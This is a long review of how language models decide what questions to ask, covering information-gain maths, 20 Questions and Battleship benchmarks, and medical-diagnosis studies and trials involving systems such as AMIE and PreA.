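Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If cause x has probability p(x), the entropy is

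H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely causes give 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H − Σ p(a) H(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a, and H(a) is the entropy that remains after hearing it. The value of information has the same form but uses expected loss:

VOI(q) = L − Σ p(a) L(a)

L is the expected loss of the best action available now, and L(a) is the expected loss of the best action after answer a. The value of a question is L minus the average of L(a) over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question is worth asking if its value exceeds the cost of asking it.

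If the model asks nothing, it should send the patient to hospital. The visit is needless three times out of four, so its expected loss is 7.5, compared with 25 for staying at home. The table compares three questions that the model could ask first.

| Question | Information gain | Expected loss afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: separates the emergency and one harmless cause from the other two | 1 bit | 2.5 | 5 |
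| B: is it the emergency? | 0.81 bits | 0 | 7.5 |
| C: is it one particular harmless cause? | 0.81 bits | 5 | 2.5 |

Question A rules out the emergency half the time. Otherwise, the emergency and one harmless cause remain, and sending the patient to hospital has an expected loss of 5, so the average loss after asking A is 2.5. Question B is less informative than A because the answer is "no" three times out of four, but it always reveals which action is right. Question C is exactly as informative as B but is worth a third as much.

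The costs of 100 and 10 are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. But whatever the two costs are, question B is worth at least as much as question A, because B reveals the only thing the decision depends on.

If B rules out the emergency, 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain about which of the three harmless causes it is. A model that asked questions only to reduce uncertainty would keep asking, but further questions have no value here because the patient can stay at home whichever cause it is. They would be useful if the three causes needed different treatments.

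The ranking also changes if the aim is to name the cause. A model that starts with A always needs two questions, while one that starts with B needs 2.25 on average, because a "no" to B leaves three causes to separate. Information gain is therefore a sensible guide when all mistakes are equally bad and the model needs to identify the answer in few questions.

These calculations assume that the patient answers correctly. If the answer to B is wrong 10% of the time, B's value falls from 7.5 to 4.25. If the answer is wrong 25% of the time, the chance of an emergency is still 10% after a "no". Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice whenever that chance is above 1 in 11 (about 9%), so the model should send them there whatever they say. The question still provides 0.14 bits of information but has no value on its own.

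A second, independent question of the same quality could change this. Two "no" answers would lower the chance of an emergency to under 4%, and the pair would be worth about 2.7 points. A model that calculates only one question ahead would ask neither.

### 20 Questions as a test

In the game of 20 Questions, a player tries to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. All wrong guesses are equally bad, so information gain is a good measure of a question's value. Twenty questions that each halve the remaining possibilities could distinguish over a million objects.

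Huang and colleagues included the game in MT-InfoSeek with 311 hidden targets. A language model answers each question "yes" or "no", or "pass" when neither fits. For example, a human annotator thought "Is a Christmas tree a living thing?" deserved a pass.

After the game, the researchers score each question using a list of candidate objects that start with equal probabilities. After each answer, they multiply a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the answer fits it, 0.02 if the answer contradicts it and 0.5 if the question has no clear answer for it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Contradicted candidates keep some probability because the answer could be wrong. Each question's score is its expected information gain divided by the remaining entropy, so a question expected to remove 0.5 of the remaining 2 bits scores 0.25.

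This score was checked against human judgement at 200 moments from the games. Two models each wrote the next question, and an annotator who did not know the scores or the hidden object chose the one that would better narrow the possibilities. The annotator chose the higher-scoring question in 153 cases (76.5%), and in 86.5% of the cases where they were most confident. This is good evidence that the score measures how well a question narrows the possibilities, which is what the annotator had to judge. But there was only one annotator, so the check doesn't show how often two people would agree.

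The candidate list is a weaker point, because for one of the two sets of objects it has 188 candidates for 200 hidden targets. Unless the targets include duplicates, at least 12 are missing from the list, and in games with those targets the score measures progress towards the wrong objects.

Models narrowed the possibilities quickly at first, but often made little progress once only similar candidates remained. They also more often asked questions that had no clear answer for many of those candidates. Part of the slowdown may therefore come from the yes-or-no format, since the differences between similar candidates, such as a rabbit and a hare, are hard to turn into a question with a clear answer.

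Mistakes by the answering model, GPT-5-mini, don't explain the failures. Two other models reviewed its replies, and it agreed with them on 99.9% of the 1,669 questions where both gave the same definite yes or no. The guessing model still failed in 72% of those games. This check leaves out the ambiguous questions, where the answering model is most likely to mislead a player.

Models whose questions had similar information gain still differed substantially in how often they named the object. They also differed substantially when they read the same finished dialogue. Information gain measures what an ideal reader could learn from an answer, and a real model may learn less.

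### Choosing questions by calculation

Information gain can also help a model choose its questions during the game. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this in four steps:

1. The model lists about 15 possible answers to the game, and a check removes any that contradict what the player has already learned.
2. The model proposes 15 questions.
3. For each question and each possible answer to the game, the model estimates how likely a "yes" would be, and a program calculates the expected information gain.
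4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.

The third step uses another form of the same formula, in which the information gain equals the current uncertainty about the reply minus the average uncertainty that would remain if one already knew the hidden object. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player knows that the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century.

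| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty if one knew who it was | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The reply to the question about metal is almost as hard to predict as the reply to the one about Europe. But it would be hard to predict even if we knew who the person was, so it gives almost no information about his identity. A method that judged questions only by how unpredictable their replies are would rate the two about equally.

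The researchers tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, using six models from 2024. They reported that it raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4o.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
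| Judged for itself which candidate question was most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Program picked the question with the most uncertain reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Program picked the question with the highest information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Highest information gain, without removing contradicted possibilities | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows how much the calculation depends on an accurate list of what is still possible. In one game, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks when the hidden person was known to be male. With such lists, using the calculation gave worse results for animals and things than skipping it.

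The method is also slow. With Qwen2.5-72B, it took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games, while direct prompting took 26 minutes. The other methods partly caught up when the games were extended to 50 questions, so part of the method's benefit is that it reaches the answer in fewer questions, which helps when a person has to answer each one.

The gains were smaller when the model had to recommend films after asking five multiple-choice questions about a simulated user's taste. A list of possible objects is easier to write than a list of possible tastes. The method also depends on choosing the right target, meaning what the questions are supposed to help the model learn. A user's favourite ice cream is hard to predict, but if it has nothing to do with films, learning it provides no information about what to recommend. If the target were the user's taste in general, the ice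 cream question would count as informative.

### When to stop asking and act

Choudhury and colleagues point out that the same framework can maximise any measure of usefulness, not just information gain. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, come closer to a value-of-information rule in a version of the board game Battleship. A "captain" tries to sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 grid with at most 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots. A "spotter", who sees the whole board, answers the questions.

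A program generates many boards that fit what the captain knows, turns each proposed question into code, and runs it on those boards to see how many would give a "yes". It allows for mistakes by the spotter. If p is the share of boards that give a "yes" and ε is the share of wrong answers, the information gain is

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(z) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability z. With 10% of answers wrong, as the researchers assumed, even a perfectly even split gains only 0.53 bits.

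The program then decides whether to ask or shoot. It asks if

0.95 × chance of a hit after the question > chance of a hit now

Suppose the best available shot has a 50% chance of hitting. Multiplying the expected chance of hitting after a question by 0.95 slightly penalizes the delay. A question expected to raise the chance to 60% is then worth asking, because 0.95 × 60% is 57%, but one expected to raise it to 52% is not, because 0.95 × 52% is just over 49%.

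With all these calculations, the small model Llama-4-Scout beat human players in 82% of simulated match-ups and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. Its targeting score, which combines how many shots hit and how many ship squares it found, rose from 0.37 to 0.76 out of 1. Choosing better questions increased information gain and cut the share of Llama's questions that could reveal nothing new from 18.5% to 0.2%, but by itself it raised the targeting scores of Llama and GPT-4o by less than 0.03. Most of the benefit came when a program also worked out where to shoot. As in 20 Questions, the models had trouble using what they had learned.

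GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from the calculated questions or shots. It asked about 8 questions per game, as did the 42 human players, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15 and tended to ask them all at the start. Current models may therefore need less help of this kind, at least in a game with simple rules.

The win rates don't account for how many questions a player asks, since the winner is whoever sinks all the ships in the fewest shots. Human players got no credit for the effort they saved by asking fewer questions, although the pairs that asked more tended to score better. The exact calculation is also much harder to use in medicine, because a program can generate every kind of legal Battleship board, but nobody can generate every kind of patient with the right probabilities.

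### Putting a price on diagnosis

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark also assigns a dollar cost to each diagnosis. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive hard cases published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences. The model or physician being tested can then ask any question or order any test, and the Gatekeeper model supplies the answers and results.

Each visit with the patient costs $300, however many questions it includes. Ordering a test ends the visit, so asking another question afterward costs another $300. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. OpenAI's o3 grades each diagnosis, marking it correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. In-house physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the grading was too strict.

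| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrated o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Orchestrated o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Orchestrated o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a budget, the orchestrated system was right in about four more cases than o3 alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The saving of $5,453 per case matters more.

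This benchmark measures accuracy and cost separately, so its results don't establish which system is best. Moving from the budgeted version to the combined panels adds 5.6 points of accuracy and $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That would be worth paying to catch a curable cancer, but not a condition that clears up by itself. To choose between the two systems, a hospital would need an estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake, as in the four-cause example.

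### How the orchestrated system chooses its next step

The orchestrated system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. The fourth proposes cheaper alternatives and rejects expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. The last checks that the panel's work is consistent and that the test names are valid.

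After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, another call to a language model estimates the cost of the proposed tests, and the panel can cancel them.

One case shows how a question can replace expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Off-the-shelf o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the start, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

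The panel weighs information against cost without calculating either of the formulas above. Instead, the language model directly estimates the probabilities and which test would be most useful. In 20 Questions, that kind of estimate did better than no deliberation but worse than an explicit calculation. A panel that calculated the value of each test might therefore do better, provided its probabilities were accurate. Accurate probabilities are much harder to ensure for rare diseases than for the animals in 20 Questions.

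Nori and colleagues found that the panel significantly improved accuracy for every model they tested except o3 and o4-mini. Those two were already highly accurate, but their costs fell significantly with the panel. The researchers did not remove the roles one at a time, so it is unclear which ones mattered. The hand sanitizer case suggests that considering an unusual cause early was at least as important as watching the budget.

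### The comparison with physicians

Much of the gap between 20% and 80% comes from the choice of physicians and cases. The 21 participants were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they had to diagnose diseases that they would normally refer to specialists. The rules barred them from using search engines, reference websites or language models, because the original cases are online. They were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor facing a puzzling patient in hospital would look things up, consult colleagues and take longer.

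Two other differences between the physicians' and models' tests seem to explain little of the gap. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' main scores cover all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56, so using the same cases would widen the gap. The physicians also made requests one at a time, whereas the models could send several together. When the researchers limited the orchestrated system to one request at a time on the 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

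The comparison also doesn't show who asks better questions. The physicians averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case, and nobody measured how many cases they would have diagnosed correctly from the full record. If they would have missed most of these diseases even with the full record, their low score reflects limited knowledge of rare conditions more than poor questioning. The benchmark includes a version of the orchestrated system that diagnoses from the opening alone and another that can only ask questions. Comparing these two would show how much the questions add, but the discussion of results focuses on the versions that can order tests.

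The cases are also unusual because none of the patients is healthy or has a minor complaint. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone with a headache would not be penalized here, but in ordinary practice it would send many people for unnecessary scans, and each false alarm could lead to further tests. The budgeted system's low average cost may therefore not carry over to a typical clinic, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

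### Questions that cost almost nothing

Once a visit has begun, additional questions are free. In a published sample run on a woman with breathlessness and swelling, the orchestrated system asked 15 questions in three batches before ordering a test. Several combined four or five questions, on topics ranging from joint pain to mould in the home. The total cost was $300, the same as for a single question.

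The fee structure also rewards asking every question before ordering any tests. A doctor who orders a blood test, sees an odd result and goes back to ask about a recent trip pays another $300. The doctor may have had no reason to ask about the trip until the result came back, so the scoring penalises the kind of follow-up that sequential diagnosis is meant to test.

Charging for each question would probably not change the overall ranking. The budgeted system costs $566 less per case than the physicians. If it typically asked 15 questions to their 6.6, each question would have to cost about $67 to cancel that saving. Tests account for most of the spending, so the benchmark is a reasonable measure of wasteful testing, but it can't identify a model that asks the patient too many questions.

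The sample run also shows how the Gatekeeper's invented findings can affect the cost. The Gatekeeper invented the woman's biopsy and leg X-ray results, and both fitted the system's leading diagnosis, Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues. If a real biopsy had been less clear, the system might have ordered more tests.

### Later tests of cost

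The published scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have appeared since. The benchmark was not public when Nori and colleagues described it, though Microsoft said it was exploring a release.

*GraphDx* (2026) tested the orchestrated system on other cases, from medical exam questions and real hospital records. With DeepSeek-V3 on the exam cases, the system improved accuracy but spent $2,460 per case. On the hospital records it spent $1,497, compared with $340 for the method that *GraphDx* proposes. The system's diagnostic score on the exam cases was 8.05 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 5.38 with the smaller Llama 3.3. The cases and the method of estimating costs differed from those in the original test, so this is not a replication, and researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune the system they are competing against. Still, the results cast doubt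 on whether the savings seen with o3 carry over to other models and more ordinary cases.

Other recent work restricts what a model can request. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) argues that a system is harder to audit when it can choose questions and tests freely, so it has the model choose from a fixed hierarchy of evidence. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain and offers the model 12 groups of tests. If the record has no result for a test, the model is told only that and is still charged for the test. This avoids inventing findings, but a sensible test can look like a waste of money just because the hospital didn't run it.

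These designs make costs easier to compare, but some leave out the conversation. *Safe to Stop?* gives the model the patient's history at the start, and *CDPR* (2026), which prices every examination in dollars, includes the history in the case record. Neither would show whether a question about hand sanitizer could have saved the cost of a brain scan. MT-InfoSeek tests the choice of questions but treats them all as equally burdensome. Pu and colleagues' gain per question accounts for interruptions, but it is calculated only after the work is done, so an agent can't use it to decide whether its next question is worth asking.

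## Trials with real users and patients

Trials with real people can test whether a model gets the facts from someone who doesn't know which ones matter, and whether that person then makes a better decision. A simulated patient answers every question, usually from a complete record, whereas real people have to decide for themselves what to mention. They also misunderstand questions, stop replying, and sometimes disregard good advice.

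### What patients leave unsaid

Patients often don't mention things they would tell a doctor who asked. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviews research on why this happens. In one set of interviews, patients and primary care physicians mentioned short visits, differing priorities and embarrassment as reasons. In a study of 6,722 emergency patients, the patient and the physician described the main complaint differently in about a third of cases. Patients typically reported two symptoms and physicians one.

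The wording of a question can also matter. In a study of 224 patients and 20 family physicians, the physicians first saw some patients as usual. Researchers then had them ask about further concerns using either "something else" or "anything else". When they said "something else", fewer concerns went unaddressed than in the earlier visits, and the visits took no longer. A simulated patient that looks up facts in a list would probably respond to both wordings alike, so a test that used such a patient could miss the effect of wording.

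Even a willing patient can give a poor account. Chouayfati and colleagues cite research showing that patients make mistakes in understanding questions, remembering what happened and describing it. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which examines real health conversations with chatbots, describes users who give incomplete context and ask leading questions that encourage the model to agree.

### The Oxford trial

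Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios, as though they had the symptoms at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

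The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

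| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model, talking with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 49% to 65% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, which did not differ significantly from the control group.

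In the table, the models named a relevant condition about 26 points less often on average in conversation than when they had the full scenario. Participants' answers then included one at least 30 points less often than the models' replies in conversation did. Better questions could reduce the first loss, but the second, larger one arose after the model had already named a relevant condition. Questions might still reduce the second loss indirectly, because a model that had asked more might have offered a shorter and more accurate list. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

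To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, but the count doesn't show how many did so because the model asked. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%.

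Some participants made the model's task harder in ways that few simulated users would. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the replies. One seems to have deliberately withheld symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

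Of the 493 people who started the study but didn't finish, 392 had seen only the opening survey. The other 101 left at similar rates from all four groups, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results. The dropout rate is also weak evidence of how many people would abandon a chatbot that asked too many questions, since the study paid participants to finish.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, compared with 43.0% for the human participants overall. They also varied far less than the human participants. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

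The simulation poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Its scores for courses of action only weakly predicted the human scores, and its scores for conditions did not predict them at all. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship remains possible for some models. The difference in average scores is much clearer, with simulated users naming a relevant condition almost twice as often as real people did.

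The participants were not ill, so they lacked a real patient's worry and direct knowledge of the symptoms. All three models are more than two years old. Newer models may ask more questions or explain themselves better, but testing this would require another trial with people, because the models in this trial already did very well when given the full scenarios.

### Chatbots that answer health questions at once

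The Oxford participants could continue the conversation, but Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) examined only the first reply in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They took 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and entered each without added instructions into the public versions of four chatbots, almost always between September and December 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written a reply judged whether it met the standard of a board-certified doctor answering in writing.

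| Chatbot | Problematic replies | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | between Claude's rate and Llama's |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The most common fault was failing to ask a needed question about the patient. The chatbots nearly always answered immediately, so the physicians recorded this fault only when it made the reply problematic. When a parent asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o didn't check that it was a penny. If the object was a button battery, the child would need emergency treatment. All four chatbots did badly on a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is.

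Some replies were unsafe for reasons other than missing context. Llama suggested using tweezers to remove modelling dough from a child's ear, which is bad advice at any age. Other replies needed a warning more than a question. GPT-4o recommended water for a constipated baby, although babies under six months should not have water. It could have asked the baby's age, but stating the age limit would have protected the baby even if the parent never replied.

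Only one physician judged each question, so the study can't show how often two would have agreed. It also didn't compare the chatbots with doctors answering the same questions. It stopped after one reply, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots would have recovered once the parent said more, though a parent who trusts the first answer may never do so.

A study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in cases written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of that study and argues that requiring the model to answer with a single letter contributed to the failures. It also rejects the simple conclusion that a natural conversation would fix them. Because the required format prevented the model from asking questions,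 the 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often the service would underestimate urgency if it could ask them.

### AMIE with patient-actors

Google designed AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to take a patient's history. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a language model further trained on transcripts of real medical visits and on simulated consultations, and compares it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. For each scenario, a trained actor had two text conversations in random order, one with AMIE and one with a physician. According to the preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the actors did not know which was which and ended each conversation within 20 minutes.

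AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

Tu and colleagues tested whether better questions explained AMIE's more accurate diagnoses by having it make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations. AMIE was about as accurate with those conversations as with its own, and more accurate than the physicians in both cases. The researchers conclude that AMIE and the physicians gathered information about equally well, but that AMIE interpreted it better. Cutting the conversations short gave a similar result, as both AMIE and the physicians had usually gathered enough information for an accurate list of diagnoses within the first ten turns.

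This is strong evidence that AMIE's advantage in diagnosis did not come from its questions, but weaker evidence that the questions were equally good. AMIE may guess a diagnosis from a conversation that skipped an important warning sign, just as GPT-5 diagnosed most of the Doctorina cases after asking almost nothing. An automatic grader also scored this comparison, although its results on the main task were close to the specialists'.

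A later study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), directly measured how well a version of AMIE drew out patients' warning signs. AMIE took the history but left individual medical advice to a supervising physician, and two groups of clinicians worked under the same restriction. Across 60 scenarios, AMIE scored 64.2% for drawing out warning signs, compared with 40.0% for primary care physicians and 51.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians were unfamiliar with this arrangement, and AMIE still missed many of the facts that a history most needs to include.

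The physicians in the early studies also had to work by text chat, which few of them use for consultations. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, acknowledge that this may have made physicians look worse than they are. The same concern applies to *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which compared AMIE with 19 physicians on 105 scenarios involving images.

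Nagda and colleagues let ten physicians see and hear the actors over video in 100 new scenarios, and built a version of AMIE that could do the same. Consultations lasted about nine minutes each. On checklists written for each scenario, AMIE scored 86% for history-taking and the physicians scored 78%. The gap was much larger for observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%, mainly because the physicians often kept to questions instead of guiding the patient through an examination. They may have been following their habits from the clinic, where they could examine the patient in person. They also had to keep their cameras off, so the consultations were still not quite like ordinary video visits.

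### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. This version ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, without medical training of its own, and followed instructions that led it through five phases, from the patient's main complaint to possible diagnoses. It used a running list of information gaps to choose its questions. Before giving an assessment, it summarised what it had understood and invited corrections.

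Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the physician or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary. One hundred patients completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who then attended their appointment. A supervising physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, the chat made the patient very distressed, the patient asked to stop, or the conversation could cause clinical harm.

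No supervisor stopped a chat. On three occasions, however, one stepped in with a remark during or after it:

- one asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have;
- one explained when the patient should seek emergency care;
- one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation lay in the future.

The first remark is the most relevant to clarifying questions, because the supervisor evidently felt that AMIE had left something important unresolved. Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone who could use only a phone. The study therefore provides little evidence about the patients for whom a missed question is most dangerous.

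AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses contained the final diagnosis, or something very close, for 90% of patients. Its first three suggestions did so for 75%, and its first for 56%. Physicians who reviewed the chats found the medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. The reviewers had no recordings of other clinicians questioning the same patients, so these figures don't show whether AMIE asked more or less than a clinician would have.

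Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether the appointments went better than they would have without it. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans as similar overall to those of the treating clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could also read AMIE's transcript, consult the patient's records and perform an examination, so the reviewers were not comparing results from two independently taken histories. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work there.

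Real patients behaved differently from actors in ways that matter for testing. The researchers had to exclude two patients who started a chat but wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their booking, one a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health problem. Older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly or had long medication lists. Patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half felt that it was honest or would keep their information confidential, and patients with those doubts may well withhold information.

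The study also casts doubt on using a model's confidence to decide when to stop asking questions, as MediQ's rule does. AMIE's confidence rose as the chats went on, whether or not it was getting closer to the right diagnosis. Its successful chats tended to include good suggestions from the first turn and to improve with further questions, while the unsuccessful ones did not improve.

### A randomized trial in two Chinese hospitals

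The best evidence with a comparison group of real patients comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit and writes a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. They randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covers 2,069 people, about a fifth of whom were relatives or other carers answering for the patient.

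Patients who used PreA alone spent three and a half minutes with it, over about nine turns. Their specialist consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 without PreA. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's report than the control report, so PreA still saved them a little over a minute per patient. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests most patients could use the chatbot by themselves.

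Patients who had used PreA also rated ease of communication with the specialist higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44 in the control group. Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 for helping to coordinate care and the control reports 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have scored better. A fairer test of PreA's questions would compare its report with one from a nurse or a paper questionnaire.

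None of the trial's main outcomes shows whether PreA asked the right questions. The specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so the notes cannot independently confirm PreA's histories. The histories and notes largely agreed in 65.8% of the cases reviewed, and most of the other cases had no notes to compare. A shorter consultation could mean that PreA had already covered the important points, or that the specialist asked less than the patient needed.

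Smaller studies have looked more closely at the histories themselves. Sorin and Klang describe a nonrandomized study in a spine clinic, where a chatbot led to more complete records on an 18-item checklist. In another study, 31 patients or carers in a children's emergency department gave medical histories to ChatGPT. Clinicians liked the summaries but noticed that details about previous visits were missing.

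### Which result applies to which use

AMIE's 90% and the Oxford participants' 34.5% don't show that a specialised system is far better than a general chatbot, because they measure different things. The first is for a list of up to seven diagnoses that AMIE produced, and the second is for what people named themselves after a chat. A closer comparison uses the suggestions each system made. AMIE's first three contained the final diagnosis for 75% of patients, and the Oxford chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, usually among two or three suggestions. This gap is much smaller, although AMIE faced a stricter standard because it had to match one final diagnosis, while the Oxford chatbots could match any condition on a list.

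The systems also had different jobs. The chatbots in the study by Draelos and colleagues had no instructions to take a history, whereas AMIE's instructions in Boston specified what to find out and when to move on. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites research on self-triage that recommends judging each tool by its use and its users. The table applies this approach to the main studies.

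| Use | Closest evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at home asks a general chatbot about symptoms | Bean and colleagues; Draelos and colleagues | Models from 2024, and no patients describing their own illness |
| A chatbot takes a history before a booked visit | Tao and colleagues; Brodeur and colleagues | Little measurement of what the chatbot failed to ask |
| A system conducts the whole consultation | Tu and colleagues; Nagda and colleagues | Actors with prepared scenarios instead of patients |

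One experiment in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the questions. The paper reports four studies of people asking about their own health, with 163 participants in total. The experiment was a randomized, blinded comparison of a baseline AI with a "Wayfinding AI" that actively asks for context. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns. In the earlier studies, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. These results are ratings, though, and participants in the smart-lock experiment were also more satisfied after answering questions, even though they accepted more faulty recommendations.

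Sorin and Klang propose a measure that doesn't depend on satisfaction. Before the chat, researchers would ask every patient the same neutral question about what they wanted to discuss. They would then check whether the chatbot asked about those concerns and whether its summary included them. The main result would be the share of patients whose main concern was missing or wrong. Checking the summary matters because the chatbot may leave out a concern that the patient stated clearly, and better questions would not fix that.

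## Training models to ask and checking the gain

Most models can ask a question when the prompt invites one, but by default they tend to answer. The leading explanation is preference tuning, a late stage of training in which people compare possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Often a reward model, trained to predict people's choices, compares the replies instead. In both cases, the rater usually judges replies without seeing the rest of the conversation, so a complete, confident answer looks helpful immediately, while the benefit of a question appears only after the user responds.

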